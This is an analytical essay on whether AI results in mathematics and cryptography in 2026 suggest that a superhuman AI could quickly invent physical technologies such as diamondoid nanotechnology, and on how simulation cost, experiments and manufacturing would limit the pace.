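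Suppose someone gives a software intelligence explosion a 40% chance, and thinks radical technology would follow within months in a quarter of those cases. The chance of both is then 10%. If a chemist shows that such technology would take decades, the 10% falls almost to zero, but the 40% doesn't change. Critics who argue only that the technology would arrive slowly therefore haven't shown that the explosion is less likely.

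Both predictions assume that an AI would reach unknown next steps before people do. In 2026 this happened several times in mathematics and cryptography.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, outside one well-understood family, has a real part of exactly one half. These zeros control how the prime numbers thin out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any size stays about as close as possible to a smooth estimate. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

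Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Over the following day, volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, then ran the proof through several checking programs (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting a proof of the hypothesis in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Terence Tao's view from March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Kruel said that discoveries of this kind have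 no signposts.

Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simpler "toy" problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". For example, the proof has to estimate a sum over primes and their powers up to some number *X*, and Claude suggested doing this with a chain of √*X* operations called theta lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million.

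According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. An earlier attempt by Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic says it produced a useful partial result by accident.

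People might also have proved the result without AI. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof using a different route, although he said it was far from ready, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The case therefore shows that AI was first, but not that people would have failed.

It's also too early to say whether the proof contains a new kind of idea or an enormous combination of old ones, though mathematicians know it is correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offers a 265-page guide for human readers, but the guide still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

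### The Navier–Stokes blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" under these equations, reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches thin, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite.

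About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17. If every agent ran the whole time, they did about a century of work between them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a blowup. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

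The agents built on a good deal of human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, so it didn't meet the prize conditions. The agents completed the hardest remaining step by finding a way to make the force smooth.

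How independently the agents worked is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work with its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models.

The blowup proof shows where the equations stop describing a fluid. They treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, and Scientific American notes that infinite speed is impossible in nature. The proof doesn't reveal a new force or kind of matter, and nobody had to run an experiment to find it.

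### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the company's Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

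HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering the key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

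The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two of the AI agents investigated the crucial idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other worked out how to use it.

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. But Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working towards such an attack, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step was missing. AI was first here too, but a person reached similar results later that week.

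Mythos also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. Its first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. It then took about a week to find the improvement. Two researchers spent nearly a month making sure the result was right, because the attack takes far too much computation to run. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it.

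### Why these results don't settle anything about physics

In all three cases, people had already posed the question, the useful background was published, and a computer could check the answer. Research on AI software is fairly similar, except that its tests use scarce compute. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can find unknown steps quickly in mathematics and computing, but they don't show how often it succeeds. For example, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, then moved them off the others when Navier–Stokes looked promising.

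Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including developing better AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. For physical technology, Yudkowsky's testing requirement is important because somebody has to build a machine before testing it, whereas a Lean checker can test a proof overnight.

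Even an AI that succeeded at theoretical physics would need experiments to find out whether a theory is true. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), mathematicians describe how one OpenAI model guessed a formula in particle theory and another proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. The proof shows what the theory implies, but not whether the theory is true.

### Cells as evidence for molecular nanotechnology

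Molecular nanotechnology would build things by placing individual atoms or molecules in exact, chosen positions. It is the usual example of what a superhuman AI might invent, and its supporters argue that it needs no new physics because living cells already do something similar. Machines in the cell called ribosomes read genetic instructions and join amino acids, one at a time, into proteins. Some of those proteins work as motors or pumps, and a bacterium can copy all this machinery in about 20 minutes.

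Cells prove that molecular machines can build more molecular machines. But many proposals call for stiff "diamondoid" machines, made of diamond-like material, which other machines would assemble atom by atom in a vacuum. Cells have never made these, so they are strong evidence for soft protein machines that work in water but much weaker evidence for diamondoid ones. Still, nobody has found a law that forbids diamondoid machines. Known physics probably allows them, though nobody has built one, so they are much more plausible than faster-than-light travel.

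### Whether simulation could replace the laboratory

An engineer who runs a molecular nanotechnology company has argued that even a superhuman AI would need years of laboratory work to make diamondoid machines. Physicists know the laws that electrons obey, but calculating what those laws imply for a large structure takes an enormous amount of computing. With the accurate methods the engineer has in mind, the computation grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take ten million times as much computing.

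Some methods need less computation, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction happens. The basic versions of some of these methods leave out the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, which matter a great deal at this scale. The engineer says that reactions designed with less demanding simulations didn't work as expected when researchers tried them in the laboratory.

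AI can sometimes learn to predict results that would take too much computing to calculate, but it needs data to learn from. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a huge public collection of structures that scientists had measured over decades. No such collection exists for diamondoid parts, and the engineer doubts that any laboratory could start producing one without years of preparation. AI might still design such machines eventually, but it probably couldn't get them right the first time by reasoning alone.

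The main reply is that the limits of today's methods may not apply to a much better chemist. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general, yet AlphaFold does it well for many natural proteins. An AI might similarly look for designs that are easy to predict. The engineer partly agrees, since large, stiff, slow-moving parts behave mechanically and are much simpler to simulate. The AI could also build in generous safety margins, as engineers do when they can't test a bridge before building it.

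The engineer points out that eighty years of research have produced no good shortcut for these calculations. One critic says it is circular to infer from this that no shortcut exists. That's too harsh, because someone who expects AI to find a shortcut can still accept eighty years of failure as evidence against one. But the evidence is weak, since people had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

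Another participant asked whether ten thousand of the best scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, could design working nanotechnology using only 10³⁰ computing operations and almost no experiments. The participant guessed that the scientists had a 40% chance. The engineer said they had none, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back, which a billion years of thought wouldn't help with.

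The comparison goes too far. Nothing the scientists know determines the number of fingers, but known laws do determine how atoms behave. What matters is how much of that behaviour they can afford to calculate. Suppose, generously, that calculating one instant for *n* electrons takes exactly *n*⁷ operations. A simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a billionth of a second takes a million steps. The entire budget would cover

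(10³⁰ / 10⁶)<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 2,700 electrons

or about 450 carbon atoms, for a billionth of a second. That is hopeless for a whole machine. But a single reaction might involve only 50 carbon atoms, and the budget would cover over four million simulations of that size. Real calculations need many more operations than this, so the true number would be much lower.

Reasoning could therefore replace many chemical experiments, though probably not all of them. Simulation is most promising for individual reactions. Without measurements, it would be harder to predict how a whole surface rearranges itself or how thousands of parts wear out together.

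Protein machines may be a quicker route. Biologists have far more data about proteins, companies already make DNA to order, and bacteria can produce a new protein overnight. An AI would still have to wait days or weeks for each round of tests, but it could use existing laboratories.

The participant who suggested the thought experiment disagrees with the engineer about nanotechnology but thinks the dispute mostly doesn't matter, because weaker AI systems will have made people obsolete before any AI is that capable. This is a good reason not to base the case for an explosion on nanotechnology.

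### Months or years after an explosion

Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests measuring a takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year.

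On the fast view, software alone produces a vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then needs only days, weeks or months to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology, computer copies of human brains and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. On the slow view, the feedback loop starts only once machines can also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect AI to make research only modestly faster.

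If the fast view is right, a country with a six-month lead in AI could develop weapons centuries ahead of its rivals'.

None of the fast view's examples clearly needs undiscovered physics, and even the spacecraft would stay below the speed of light. The difficulty is fitting three centuries of progress into three months, which is 1,200 times the old pace. An experiment that used to take three weeks would have to finish in 25 minutes, unless the AI could do without nearly all such experiments.

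Faster thinking alone wouldn't be enough because, as in AI research, the work that AI can't speed up limits progress. If experiments take half the time in a field, an AI that thought instantly would only double the pace. To reach 1,200 times the old pace, it would also have to cut the time spent on experiments to 1/600 of what it was, by running fewer of them, running them faster, or both.

Robots could run many independent experiments at once, but they couldn't do this when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A chain of 20 experiments that take a month each will take 20 months, however clever the AI is. Historians of science could test the fast view by choosing a field such as biochemistry and working out the shortest chain of experiments that would have been enough to develop it. A very short chain would make the fast view more plausible.

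Manufacturing adds another delay. An AI with a perfect design for a new factory would still need steel, power and machine tools, and would have to use existing factories to make them. Self-copying machines could eventually remove much of this delay, but someone would have to build the first one with ordinary equipment. On present evidence, a software explosion within months is easier to defend than a physical revolution within weeks of it. The physical revolution would more plausibly take several years, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

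### Four questions about a claimed invention

When someone claims that a superhuman AI would quickly invent something, readers can ask which physical law permits it, what data are missing, which experiment would take longest, and what somebody would have to build.

| Claimed invention | Law that permits it | Missing data | Slowest experiment | What somebody must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster attack on a signature scheme | None needed beyond mathematics | None | Running the attack on a small key | Nothing |
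| A new protein machine | Ordinary chemistry, as in cells | How the new protein behaves in water or in a cell | Making and testing each version | Little, because suitable laboratories exist |
| A diamondoid factory | Probably ordinary chemistry | Measurements of the reactions and surfaces | Assembling parts and checking that they work | New instruments, then the first machines |
| A warp drive | None known to permit it | Whether a suitable source of negative energy exists | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
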